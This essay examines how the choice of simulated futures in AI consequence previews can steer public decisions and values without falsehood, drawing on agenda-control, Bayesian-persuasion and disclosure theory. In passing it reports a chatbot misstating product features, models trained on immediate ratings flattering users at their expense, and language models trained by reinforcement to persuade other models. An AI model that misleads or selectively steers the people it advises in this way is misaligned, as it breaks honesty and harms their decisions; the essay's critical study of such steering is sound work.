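# Who chooses the futures an AI shows the public, and how that choice can steer values

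## What a preview of consequences is, and what has to be chosen to make one

A consequence preview is a simulated account of what would follow from a choice, shown to people before they make it. Public bodies have published such accounts for decades, including budget projections, traffic models and, in the Netherlands, official calculations of how each party's election programme would affect the economy. AI has made previews cheaper and more vivid. Software that runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can simulate how thousands of residents would respond to a policy, and other software can turn the result into a street that a viewer explores on a screen. The selector is the person, firm, agency or AI system that decides what a preview simulates and displays. This role deserves study because a selector can influence a decision without saying anything false.

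Suppose a city must choose between two housing plans. The compact plan allows eight-storey buildings around the existing tram stops. The edge plan opens farmland on the outskirts to houses with gardens. Before residents vote, the council asks an AI system to show them what life in 2045 would be like under each plan. Even if the system is honest and the city keeps excellent records, somebody has to make nine choices before the system can show residents anything.

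### From two plans to one display

The display shows two options because the council asked about two. The city could also convert empty offices or tax vacant flats. Housing records show what the city has built and who lives there, but they don't list the plans worth considering, and residents can't see what 2045 would look like under a plan that nobody simulates.

The selector also has to choose a baseline, the future to compare the others against, which is usually "no change in policy". For housing, that could mean at least two things. The zoning law might stay frozen while the population grows, or the council might keep amending it every few years, as it always has. Suppose rent would take 45% of a typical household's income in 2045 under the frozen law, 36% under the usual amendments, and 33% under the compact plan. The plan then lowers rent's share of income by 12 percentage points compared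 with the frozen law, or by 3 compared with the usual amendments. Both figures are correct, and records can't be used to choose between them, because they stop at the present and the baseline is a guess about what the council would do without the plan.

A scenario is one set of assumptions about how the world develops, together with the results simulated from them. Migration, interest rates and summer heat could all go several ways by 2045, and a computer can run far more combinations than anyone can read. In a project on Japan's future, Kyoto University and the company Hitachi linked 149 social factors in a causal model, simulated about 20,000 futures for 2018 to 2052, and grouped them into 23 representative scenarios (Japan for Sustainability, 2017). Their later global version used 294 indicators and again 20,000 runs (Kyoto University and Hitachi, 2025). Any grouping needs a rule for which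 futures count as alike. A city treasurer would group two futures that differ only in street noise, but someone with a bedroom on the tram line would separate them.

Someone also has to choose when the display ends, in this case 2045. That choice affects which consequences people see, because construction dust and debt come well before new trees give shade. If the roads and sewers in the edge plan need replacing in the 2060s, a display that ends in 2045 leaves out the bill. Engineers can estimate when that bill will come due, but measurement can't settle how much today's voters owe the people who will pay it.

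Whoever makes a preview also has to choose whose lives it follows. A film about a family moving into a new house, or a pensioner who can walk to the tram, is more pleasant than one about a tenant whose building is torn down. Averaging over all residents is also a choice, because it hides the differences that people vote on. Simulating residents with a language model can introduce further errors. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models matched the broad averages of human surveys but produced too little variation, and gave different answers when researchers reworded the prompt. Such a simulation is probably least accurate for unusual households.

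Next, the selector needs measures, the quantities by which a preview reports its outcomes. Whether neighbours know each other tends to be left out simply because it is harder to compute than rent, commuting time or emissions. Costs can be left out too. For *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) recruited 200 people online to play citizens of a fictional city and vote on a street redesign. They modelled the redesign on a project in Lausanne, Switzerland, that adds bike lanes, trees and benches and removes parking spaces. The official consultation documents gave neither costs nor timelines, and the researchers, who mirrored those documents, left them out too. When participants could question an AI guide afterwards, funding was their largest concrete concern.

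Developers also have to choose how to show uncertainty. If rents come out lower under the compact plan in 80% of the runs, the caption can read "probably cheaper" or "one chance in five of paying more". The 80% itself depends on which inputs the developers let vary, because an input they hold fixed adds nothing to the spread of results. A film of a street shows only one version of it, so it can't show a range.

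The maker of a preview also has to choose its words and pictures. The same building can be described as "towers" or as "eight storeys", and shown with or without sun. The Lausanne experiment tested presentation while holding the facts constant. Half of the participants read text with still images, and the other half watched narrated 360-degree video of the redesigned street. The video group remembered more, and in the part about trees they mentioned the lost parking less often and the environmental benefits more often. In later conversation with a second AI guide, 63% of them named somebody who would benefit from the new street, against 44% of the readers. The vote hardly differed, at 97% approval against 95%. We can't conclude much from this about whether presentation can swing a vote, because approval was so high that there was little room for a difference. Hausladen and colleagues call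 for a test on a more divisive project.

The last choice is order, since one of the two plans has to appear first. The council can shuffle the order from resident to resident, which balances the effect across the city, but each resident still sees only one order. Order also complicated the Lausanne experiment. All the participants met a factual guide before a reflective one, so the experiment could not cleanly separate the effect of a guide's role from the effect of its position.

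Good data narrow each of these choices by ruling out, for example, a baseline in which the population halves overnight or a rent figure that contradicts the model. But even if only three defensible settings remain at each of the nine steps, the selector could produce 19,683 different displays, and the numbers in all of them could be sound.

### Influence without falsehood

Political scientists and communication scholars have names for most of what a selector can do. One is agenda-setting, which means influencing which matters or options people consider, as distinct from what they conclude about them. The term comes from Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's 1972 study of 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked the voters which issues mattered most and compared the answers with the issues the news media covered most. The two rankings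 were nearly the same. A correlation in one town could not show whether the coverage influenced the voters or the voters influenced the coverage, so later researchers ran experiments.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made a related point about power in 1962. Their colleagues measured power by watching who won when a community made a decision. Bachrach and Baratz objected that a person also exercises power by keeping a matter from coming up for decision, and that a count of winners and losers misses this. The office conversions that nobody simulated are a small example, because they drop out without a vote.

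Salience is how readily a consideration comes to mind when a person decides. Priming means making a consideration more salient so that people give it more weight in a later judgement. For example, residents who have just watched ten minutes of flooding will tend to judge both housing plans by flood risk. Framing means describing a matter in a way that stresses some aspects over others, as with the towers and the eight storeys. Scholars disagree about where priming ends and framing begins, and a single image can do both.

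Selective disclosure is showing true information while leaving out other true information that bears on the choice. Selection neglect is the audience's mistake of treating what they see as all there is, or as a fair sample of it. The participants who asked how the city would pay for the Lausanne street avoided this mistake, at least about money. But everyone knows that streets cost money, and it is much harder to notice that a scenario is missing if one has never heard of it.

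A preview can be slanted without lies or forecasting errors. A liar says something he or she believes to be false, and somebody can usually catch a false statement by checking it. In an example from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping chatbot told a customer that two products had the required screen resolution when neither did. A forecasting error needs no bad intent, and time exposes it. Aaru, a company that predicts behaviour with simulated populations, got the 2024 American election wrong, as the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), and the mistake was clear within days. A slanted preview can pass both tests, because each statement in it agrees with the records and each forecast about the winning plan may have come true by 2045. Nobody can ever check the forecasts about the losing plan, because that plan is never carried out.

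### The tools of late 2026 and who gets to see them

Tax and benefit simulators are the most open of the existing tools. PolicyEngine, a nonprofit, runs a free web application that covers the United States and the United Kingdom. A user designs a reform and sees its effect on the government's budget, on poverty and inequality, and on the net income of a household like their own. *policyengine* (Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a microsimulation tool, meaning that it applies the tax rules to every household in a large survey sample and adds up the results. Users choose the reforms, but the developers chose which effects to measure, though the code is open and a programmer can add other measures. Voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires that match a voter's answers to parties' positions, are also open to the public, but they compare promises and don't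 simulate consequences.

Simulations with language-model agents have so far been given mostly to officials. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 12,278 simulated people at a university graduation ceremony. Each has a persona, a social group and a limited view of what is happening nearby. When something in that view changes, such as a new announcement or an approaching fire, a language model picks a destination for the agent, writes a reason and sometimes sends a message to the agent's group. An ordinary physics program then moves the crowd. Users can move an exit or reword the announcement and watch what happens. Five emergency planners tried it. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes about 16 months that three of the same researchers had earlier spent with a university's emergency team. The planners there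 used the simulations to change volunteer training and evacuation procedures, but did not treat them as forecasts. According to the researchers, such systems had rarely been used outside academic demonstrations before then.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated debate with a real deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens studies and discusses an issue. Simulated citizens can appear to deliberate without reflecting the opinions of the population they represent, and they can change their stance without having responded to each other. Anyone who wanted to use such a debate to choose a policy would need to check for both problems first.

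Foresight units, which explore long-term futures for governments, also work with officials. Various local governments in Japan have used the Kyoto and Hitachi technology. In Hitachi's description of the climate planning version, the simulator generates tens of thousands of futures and groups similar ones, and decision-makers look through several of them. Some places have a "decision theater", a room with large screens where officials, experts and community representatives change a simulation's assumptions together. Esposito and De Cremer (2025), in *The Future is Coded*, expect generative AI to make these rooms common and to open foresight to more people. They also ask who will set the parameters, and recommend that cities record which scenarios the AI generated and on what basis. Their example of a city debating climate adaptation is hypothetical.

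Most of the commercial money has gone into simulated populations, and clients see the results. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that Simile, which builds "agentic twins" of real consumers, reached a valuation of $2 billion in July. The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of the twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Aaru, valued at almost $1 billion, has worked for McDonald's and the consultancy EY. MatrAIx's *Simulating the World with 8.3 Billion Persona Agents* describes an open-source project on a still larger scale for testing AI models and digital products. The polling company Gallup is testing Simile's method with agents built from interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. Marlar and Ritter write in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that the simulated answers came close enough to human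 ones, especially on topics similar to those in the interviews, to justify more research, but that Gallup will not use them for its published population estimates.

These firms simulate the public for clients, while a consequence preview shows the public a simulated future, but the two could easily be combined. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes how political campaigns can already test messages on focus groups of synthetic voters. A selector could show all 19,683 housing displays to a simulated electorate and publish the one that wins the most votes for the compact plan. Hausladen and colleagues offer their own experiment, which used human participants, as a way for cities to test information packages before release. A city could use it equally well to find a clear display or one that wins approval.

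### Choosing values by looking at their consequences

Some people propose extending previews from votes on housing to long-term values, such as how much growth to give up for equality. A public would settle these values by looking at simulated consequences, revising its view and looking again. *AI tools for strategic awareness*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches one part of this process, "scenario planning on tap". Anyone could call up coherent stories about where a course of action might lead, and then vary the assumptions.

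The most exact argument for looking first comes from the training of chatbots. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train the model towards answers with high ratings. Liang and colleagues point out that a rater who has just received advice must guess how the advice will turn out, and that the advice itself colours the guess. Write s for the state of the world, z for the rater's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) for the benefit the rater can expect from there on. Then:

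- foresight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the rater's own belief, b(s | z);
- hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a simulator that has not seen the conversation.

Flattering advice raises the foresight value by changing the belief b, but it cannot raise the hindsight value this way because the simulator's s does not depend on what the adviser told the rater. The researchers tested this in a simulated shop with three products per visit. A customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the researchers trained small Llama models on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the true score fell below zero. Both rose when raters saw simulated outcomes before rating. Another language model played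 the customers during training, and a study with human participants had results in the same direction.

This is a good reason to prefer judgement after a preview to judgement before one, but the housing vote doesn't meet two of its conditions. First, the shopper knows beforehand which feature the product must have, so the outcome settles whether the advice was good, whereas the residents are still deciding what to want. Second, the simulator in the shop isn't designed to produce a particular rating. Liang and colleagues can tolerate an inaccurate simulator because its errors are independent of the advice being judged. If whoever picks the simulated outcomes hopes for a certain verdict, the errors are no longer independent.

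*Simulating Values*, a chapter of the online book *Society in Silico* by the founder of PolicyEngine, goes further and proposes to forecast what people would value after long reflection, with simulators supplying the consequences. It argues against simply asking people because survey replies reflect momentary framing and group loyalty, values change over time, and real deliberation is slow and expensive. In a trial on 17 questions from a long-running American survey, GPT-4o missed the 2024 results by an average of 4.8 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for extending past trends in a straight line and 10.6 for predicting the historical average. The chapter claims a 2.2-fold improvement over extrapolation, but its own figures show that improvement only over the historical average. Every method missed a fall in acceptance of same-sex relations from 72% to 55%. The chapter still projects acceptance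 to 2100 with an 80% range of 22 points, narrower than its 30-point range for 2050, which is hard to believe. It concedes that any definition of "reflection" brings in values of its own and that such forecasts could help manipulators, though it replies that the second point is true of all social science.

The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij has a related idea, "modelled democracy", in which a statistical model estimates what voters would have preferred had they been informed. Like value forecasting, this replaces people's own reflection with a model's output, whereas a preview at least leaves residents to reflect for themselves.

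Its supporters can also say that everyone who makes a decision relies on some picture of the future. Residents who never see a display will vote based on the futures they can imagine, which Yukiko Morimoto, who developed Hitachi's climate simulator, puts at two or three at most. A reader of Forethought's piece who has experience in scenario planning objects that much of the exercise's value comes from getting the relevant people into a room and making them think about the future for a while. Automation could cause them to lose that skill. It could also narrow the range of options, because officials who hear that the computer has found four may not look for a fifth.

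## Theory: how far a selector can steer a choice without saying anything false

An example with two plans and four equally likely futures shows what selection can do. Plan A gives residents 10 points of benefit in three of the futures and takes away 20 points in the fourth, when the river floods. Plan B gives them 3 points in all four.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 (flood) | Best | Median | Mean | Worst |
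|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 10 | −20 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | −20 |
| Plan B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Plan A has the better best case and median, and plan B has the better mean and worst case. A selector who shows all four futures can still decide which plan comes out ahead by choosing which of these figures to print in large type. Each figure has a legitimate use. A household that would lose its home in the flood has good reason to focus on the worst case. A city that makes many independent decisions of this size has reason to focus on the mean, because its gains and losses will tend to even out. But a resident with no settled view about risk may rely on whichever figure is most prominent.

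If the selector leaves out the flood, plan A averages 10 against plan B's 3 and wins on every measure. A selector who prefers plan B can instead show the flood and only one good future, which gives plan A an average of −5. Depending on which futures the selector shows, plan A's average is 10, 2.5, 0, −5 or −20, and each is a correct average of the futures shown.

The selector can get a similar result without leaving anything out. Suppose the display splits the first future into two versions, one with a new school and one without, and lists five scenarios instead of four. Each version should get a weight of one eighth, but residents who weight all five scenarios equally will calculate an average of 4 for plan A, and plan B loses. The same thing can happen with the 23 scenarios that Kyoto University and Hitachi distilled from 20,000 runs, if readers take the 23 to be equally likely.

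The closer the two plans are in average value, the less slant the selector needs. If p is the probability of the flood, plan A is worth 10 − 30p on average, which equals the other plan's 3 points when p is 7/30, or about 23%. The true probability is 25%, so the selector only has to make the flood seem slightly less likely than it is. If the flood meant losing 100 points instead of 20, residents who compare averages would prefer plan A only if they put the probability below about 6%.

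So far, the residents have believed whatever they saw. Most of the theory is about people who are harder to steer, and the oldest part is about committees.

### Choosing the order of the votes

Suppose that a committee of three has to choose between the compact plan (A), the edge plan (B) and converting empty offices (C). The members rank them as follows:

- member 1: A, then B, then C;
- member 2: B, then C, then A;
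- member 3: C, then A, then B.

Members 1 and 3 prefer A to B, members 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and members 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each member's ranking is consistent. If the committee votes on two plans and then puts the winner up against the third, the plan that enters last always wins. A chair who wants C opens with A against B, and A wins but then loses to C. The chair can get A by opening with B against C, or B by opening with C against A.

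Members who anticipate this can vote strategically. When the chair opens with A against B, member 1, who likes C least, can work out that A would then lose to C, while B would beat C. Member 1 therefore votes for B, and B wins the contest. But a chair who expects strategic voting can adapt. Opening with B against C now produces C. Everyone can see that B would lose to A in the second round, so the first vote is really between A and C, and C beats A.

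*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) shows that the problem goes well beyond three plans and three people. In its model, each possible policy is a point in a space with two or more dimensions, such as building height and parking. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers whatever lies closer to it. Unless some point beats or ties with every other, which almost never occurs, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, so whoever controls the agenda can reach any outcome. The conditions for this are demanding. The agenda-setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to propose as many alternatives as it takes, in any order, and the voters must vote sincerely at every step. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to much more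 general preferences.

The chain can even end with an outcome that is worse for everyone than the starting point. Suppose three districts get 40 million each from the city budget, and each votes for any budget that gives it more than the current one. The setter proposes 41, 41 and 0, and the first two districts approve. Next comes 42, 0 and 1, which the first and third approve. Then the setter proposes 0, 1 and 2, which the second and third approve, leaving all three districts far below their original 40 million.

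Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried agenda control on a real group, a large flying club to which they both belonged, and described the result in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote in one meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about these. Without telling the others, Plott and Levine designed an agenda to lead the club to the fleet that one member liked best, and the club chose that fleet. Because the club might have chosen it anyway, they also ran laboratory experiments. They concluded that controlling the agenda is enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though they couldn't yet say exactly which ones.

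Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, give part of the answer. On a map of the voters' favourite points, they draw every line that leaves no more than half of the points on either side. The smallest circle that touches all these lines is called the yolk. If the yolk is a single point, that point beats every other point and the setter can only lead the group closer to it. If the yolk is small, the setter can easily move the group towards the centre of opinion, but leading the group outwards would typically take an impractically long agenda, or one that swings wildly from side to side. Voters who won't support tiny improvements limit the setter further. The budget swindle above would have failed at the first vote if the districts had ignored a gain of one million.

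Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally vote on the status quo last, so any proposal that wins must beat doing nothing. A preview's baseline plays a similar role, except that the selector also chooses the baseline. In the housing example, a plan that brings rent to 40% of income looks better than a baseline where the zoning law stays frozen (45%) but worse than one where the usual amendments continue (36%).

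Strategic voting limits an agenda setter's power less than theorists once thought. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, the argument that it greatly reduces this power assumes that the winner of each vote is then voted on against the next proposal. Congress often uses other kinds of agenda, and when these are included, the setter has more influence, even if everyone votes strategically.

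The order of votes has no effect when one option, called a Condorcet winner, beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Anesi and Yu (2025) prove in *No Way Out* that this immunity to voting order has a drawback when a committee decides repeatedly and learns from what it tries. Suppose that a lobby gets its favourite policy adopted once. If the agenda can influence the committee, this may backfire, because the committee learns about a different policy than it otherwise would have and may end up choosing the lobby's policy less often. If the committee always picks the Condorcet winner, getting the policy adopted in one period can never reduce the total number of times it is adopted. A simulation is an easier way to learn about a policy than a trial, so a selector who decides which policies people learn about may keep some influence even where the order of votes gives none.

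McKelvey's theorem applies only partly to previews, because a selector controls what people look at but not what they vote on. Residents can ask about a plan that nobody simulated. A referendum on two plans has no order of votes to manipulate. Someone with a consistent ranking who compares plans two at a time will reach the same favourite in any order.

The shortlist is more vulnerable to steering. When the three committee members above vote on two plans at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If only simulated plans reach the ballot, whoever chooses which two to simulate can get any of the three plans elected.

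One person's preferences can also form a circle when they judge by several measures. Suppose a resident compares plans on rent, commuting time and green space, and prefers whichever plan wins on two of the three. If the three measures rank the plans the way the three committee members did, this resident prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An AI guide that shows two plans at a time and drops the loser can then lead the resident to any of them. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and 17 of them made circular choices.

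### Choosing the test

Economists have studied how far a selector can sway people who reason perfectly and know that the selector is biased. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and a judge who decides whether to convict. The same numbers can describe a city council and its residents. Suppose that 30% of plans of a certain kind are good, that residents know this, and that they will adopt a plan if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. The council wants the plan adopted whether or not it is good. Residents always reject the plan if there is no display, and adopt it 30% of the time if the display reveals everything.

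The council can do better with a lenient test. It could simulate the plan in a heatwave mild enough that every good plan passes, and some bad ones do too. Let q be the share of bad plans that pass. Residents who see a pass use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(good | pass) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

This reaches 0.5 when 0.7q equals 0.3, so the council sets the heatwave at the level where q is 3/7. A plan then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so residents adopt it 60% of the time. Out of 100 such plans, 30 good ones pass, 30 bad ones pass and 40 bad ones fail. Residents know all of this, so when they see a pass, they correctly conclude that the plan is as likely to be good as bad, which is just enough for them to say yes.

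No other test gets the council a yes more than 60% of the time. A rational person's belief after seeing the evidence, averaged over all the results that could have come up, must equal their belief beforehand. If residents say yes with probability a, and their belief is at least 0.5 whenever they do, then their average belief is at least 0.5a. That average has to be 0.3, so a can't exceed 0.6. With only two possible states, good and bad, the highest possible chance of a yes is the prior belief divided by the belief needed for a yes. If residents insisted on 90% confidence, the best test would persuade them one third of the time.

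Residents do not benefit from this arrangement. Without a display, they reject every plan and are right about 70 in 100. With the lenient test, they are right about the 30 good plans and the 40 bad ones that fail, which is also 70.

The council has this power because residents must say yes or no. If they instead funded the plan in proportion to their confidence in it, expected funding would be 30% of the maximum under every possible test, because their beliefs must average 0.3 across the test's possible results. A large electorate may behave similarly, since different voters need different amounts of convincing. If the levels of confidence they require are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the share in favour always equals the shared belief, and no test can raise the average share above 30%. But majority rule still makes the outcome yes or no, so the council can benefit from a test that gives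 the plan half of the vote in 60% of cases and nothing in the other 40%. If a tie is enough to carry the plan, it has a 60% chance of winning.

All of this assumes that the council can commit. It must choose the test before it knows the result, residents must know which test it chose, and it can't distort or hide the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give several cases where something like this holds. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals only consider clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. The outcome is the same even if the council can hide a result, as long as it can't fake one and residents know which test it ran. If the council can't commit at all, it never gains more than it would with commitment, so 60% is an upper limit.

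That ceiling protects only people who understand what the selector is doing. An AI simulator makes it easy to try a hundred heatwaves overnight and publish one that the plan survives. Residents who know this should give a published pass very little weight. If they instead think they are seeing a single test, fixed in advance, they will adopt the plan whenever the council finds a mild enough heatwave, which it nearly always can with a simulator.

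The council also has to know what residents believe beforehand. Suppose it designs its test for a prior of 0.3, but residents start at 0.25. After a pass, their belief is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 3/7), or about 0.44, so they never adopt the plan. A cautious council would use a stricter test that only a third of bad plans pass. That test still persuades residents who start at 0.25, and if they start at 0.3, they adopt the plan 53% of the time. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies the general problem, with an experienced judge who knows how common guilt is and an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't. The simulated populations that AI companies now sell could help a selector estimate residents' starting beliefs and so use a smaller safety margin.

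### When silence gives the selector away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that selective disclosure shouldn't work for a seller who can't lie but may stay silent. Suppose that plans come in five equally common grades of flood safety, from 1 to 5, and that a developer can publish a verified grade or say nothing. If nobody published, residents would assume that every plan was average, a 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would want to publish. The unpublished grades would then be 1 to 3, which average 2, so developers with a 3 would publish too. That would leave grades 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so developers with a 2 would also publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when only the developers with a 1 stay silent and residents can infer their grade.

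The same reasoning would protect residents in the example with four futures. If they know the selector simulated four and see only three, they can guess that the fourth made the selector's preferred plan look bad.

The argument needs people to know what the selector could have shown them. In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out that silence is ambiguous if the seller may simply have no information. Suppose that one plan in four would put homes on land that floods, and that the developer has simulated flooding with probability h. A developer who has good news publishes it, and one who has bad news stays quiet. The probability that a silent plan floods is then

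0.25 / (1 − h + 0.25h).

If residents are certain that the developer ran the simulation (h = 1), this probability is 100%. It falls to 40% if they think there is an even chance that the developer ran it. If they think the chance is one in ten, the probability is 27%, barely above the 25% they started with, so the developer can hide the flood without making them much more suspicious.

Residents looking at an AI preview will usually be closer to one in ten than to certainty, at least for anything they wouldn't have thought of themselves. Every preview also leaves out nearly everything. If a display shows ten futures out of 20,000 runs, viewers can't take each of the 19,990 omissions as a sign that the selector is hiding something unfavourable. Milgrom (2008), *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, includes a small consequence preview among its examples. A furnace salesman displays a chart on which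 one model has a lower projected lifetime cost, counting purchase and fuel. The chart may be correct, but a sceptical customer still needs to know what other charts the salesman could have brought, perhaps one with different fuel prices or a shorter lifetime.

People are also less suspicious than the argument requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, even though the game, unlike a city's housing simulator, was simple enough for everyone to understand what the sender was holding back.

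In the 2015 version of Jin and colleagues' paper, receivers drew better conclusions when they learned how often senders disclosed each level of quality. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For a preview, this could mean publishing how often the selector shows simulated futures that are bad for its preferred plan, compared with good ones. But someone would first have to count the futures it didn't show.

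### Rival selectors

If residents can't tell what is missing, an opponent of the plan might tell them. After the plan passes the council's lenient test, residents are 50% confident that it is good and are about to say yes. An opponent who can run any further test would then pick one that proves the plan good in 2% of cases and otherwise lowers residents' confidence to 49%, so that they reject the plan 98% of the time. The council can respond with another test, which raises confidence from 49% back to 50% in 98% of cases and shows that the plan is bad in the other 2%. As long as residents are unsure, either the council or the opponent gains by running another test, so the exchange stops only when the evidence settles the question.

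Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica showed in 2017 that competition never reduces what the public learns if each sender can add any amount of information to what the others provide. Otherwise, adding senders can reduce it. An opponent who can't run the council's simulator or access its housing data doesn't meet that condition.

The senders' interests also matter. The developers of the compact plan and the edge plan have reason to expose each other's flood risks, but neither has any reason to simulate converting the empty offices, which would need no new building. In 1986 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition can protect even unsophisticated people if, whenever they are about to make a mistake, somebody with the relevant facts wants to correct it. If nobody speaks for the office conversions, or for tenants who haven't moved to the city yet, that condition isn't met, and rival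 simulations are a weaker safeguard.

In these models, residents also take in everything the rival selectors produce. Someone who watches one ten-minute film and ignores the reply is in the same position as someone with a single selector. The models also leave out the advantage a selector has when its film comes first or is more fun to watch.

### People who take the display at face value

Selection neglect removes the 60% ceiling. In experiments that Benjamin Enke published in 2020, participants had to estimate a number from several clues, but saw only the clues that pointed the same way as their first one. They knew this rule and could have worked out roughly what the hidden clues were. Many just averaged the clues they saw, though fewer did so when Enke drew their attention to the missing ones.

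With the flood left out, residents who reason like this see plan A beating plan B by 10 to 3. Even someone who suspects a hidden disaster of the right size will still choose plan A on the mean if they give it a 20% chance instead of 25%. Careful residents can't protect the others, because misleading just over half of the voters is enough to decide a majority vote.

The theory of salience that Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2012 makes a different prediction about what happens when the flood is on display. In their model, people give extra weight to the futures in which the options differ most. For two outcomes x and y, they suggest measuring this as

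salience = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ),

where θ is a small positive number. With θ at 0.1, each good future scores 7/13.1, or 0.53, and the flood scores 23/23.1, or almost 1. People then rank the futures by salience and shrink the weight of each by a factor δ for every step down the ranking. With δ at 0.7, a value the three economists use, the flood gets a weight of 32% instead of 25%. Plan A is now worth 0.3 on average instead of 2.5, and plan B's lead grows from 0.5 points to 2.7.

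If this is right, even a complete display moves people, in this case towards plan B. Someone who favours plan A therefore gains more from leaving out the flood scenario than you would expect from the plain averages, while someone who favours plan B can insist on full disclosure and look public-spirited. A neutral display also becomes hard to define. Printing the correct 25% next to the flood would not solve the problem in the model, because people overweight the flood when the two plans' outcomes differ so much in it, even if they know its probability.

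A selector may also leave the facts alone and supply the explanation. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam describe a persuader who hides nothing and offers a model, an account of how the data came about. People accept the model if it explains the data better than the account they had before, and then draw the conclusions that follow from it. They make no allowance for the fact that the persuader picked the model after seeing the data.

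A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a city has built flats at five tram stops, one after another, and nearby rents rose after the first three projects and fell after the last two. By default, residents assume that all five projects had the same unknown chance of lowering rents, and that every value of that chance was equally likely before the first project. They would then put the chance that a sixth project lowers rents at (2 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 43%. The council suggests that only the last two projects are a guide to the future, because the city began to require cheaper flats after the third. If residents accept this, their estimate rises to (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%.

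The new account also fits better. Under the default, the probability of three failures followed by two successes is 1/60. If the chance of success could change after the third project, the probability is 1/4 × 1/3, or 1/12, five times as high. Residents who judge accounts by fit will therefore accept the council's, and if they require 50% confidence they will switch from no to yes. The new rule may have made the difference. But even if luck decided all five results, someone who looks at them afterwards can nearly always find a point at which things seem to have changed. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that people are easiest to mislead when the true explanation fits badly, as it does when outcomes are very random.

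Consequence previews are unusually vulnerable to this because they come with explanations built in. A simulator contains an account of how rents respond to building, and a narrator can add another. Publishing every run wouldn't solve the problem, because the persuader in this model doesn't need to hide any. A rival can offer a different explanation, but people who judge explanations by fit will choose the one that matches the past most closely, which may not be the true one.

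### Language models as senders and receivers

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) tried to test the theory of Bayesian persuasion by having one language model, the sender, try to persuade another. They took 475 controversial claims from four collections of human arguments. For each claim, the sender used either a single message or three rounds of conversation to try to raise the other model's support, measured from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations old.

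DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest sender against Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. It raised support by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it by 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o by 0.06 and 0.62. Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, rewarding it whenever it moved the receiver in the intended direction. They trained it only against the 8B model, but it also did better against two other receivers. The table compares its average gains from one message and from three rounds with those of DeepSeek-R1.

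| Sender | Llama-3.1-8B as receiver | Qwen2.5-7B as receiver | Mistral-7B as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | −0.01 / 0.21 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 1.21 / 1.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.86 | 1.45 / 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 / 1.27 | 0.71 / 1.06 | 1.48 / 1.81 |

With a single message, the size of the shift depended more on the receiver than on the sender. Mistral, which seems to have agreed with almost any message, moved 1.21 points with the weakest sender, about five times as far as Llama moved with the strongest.

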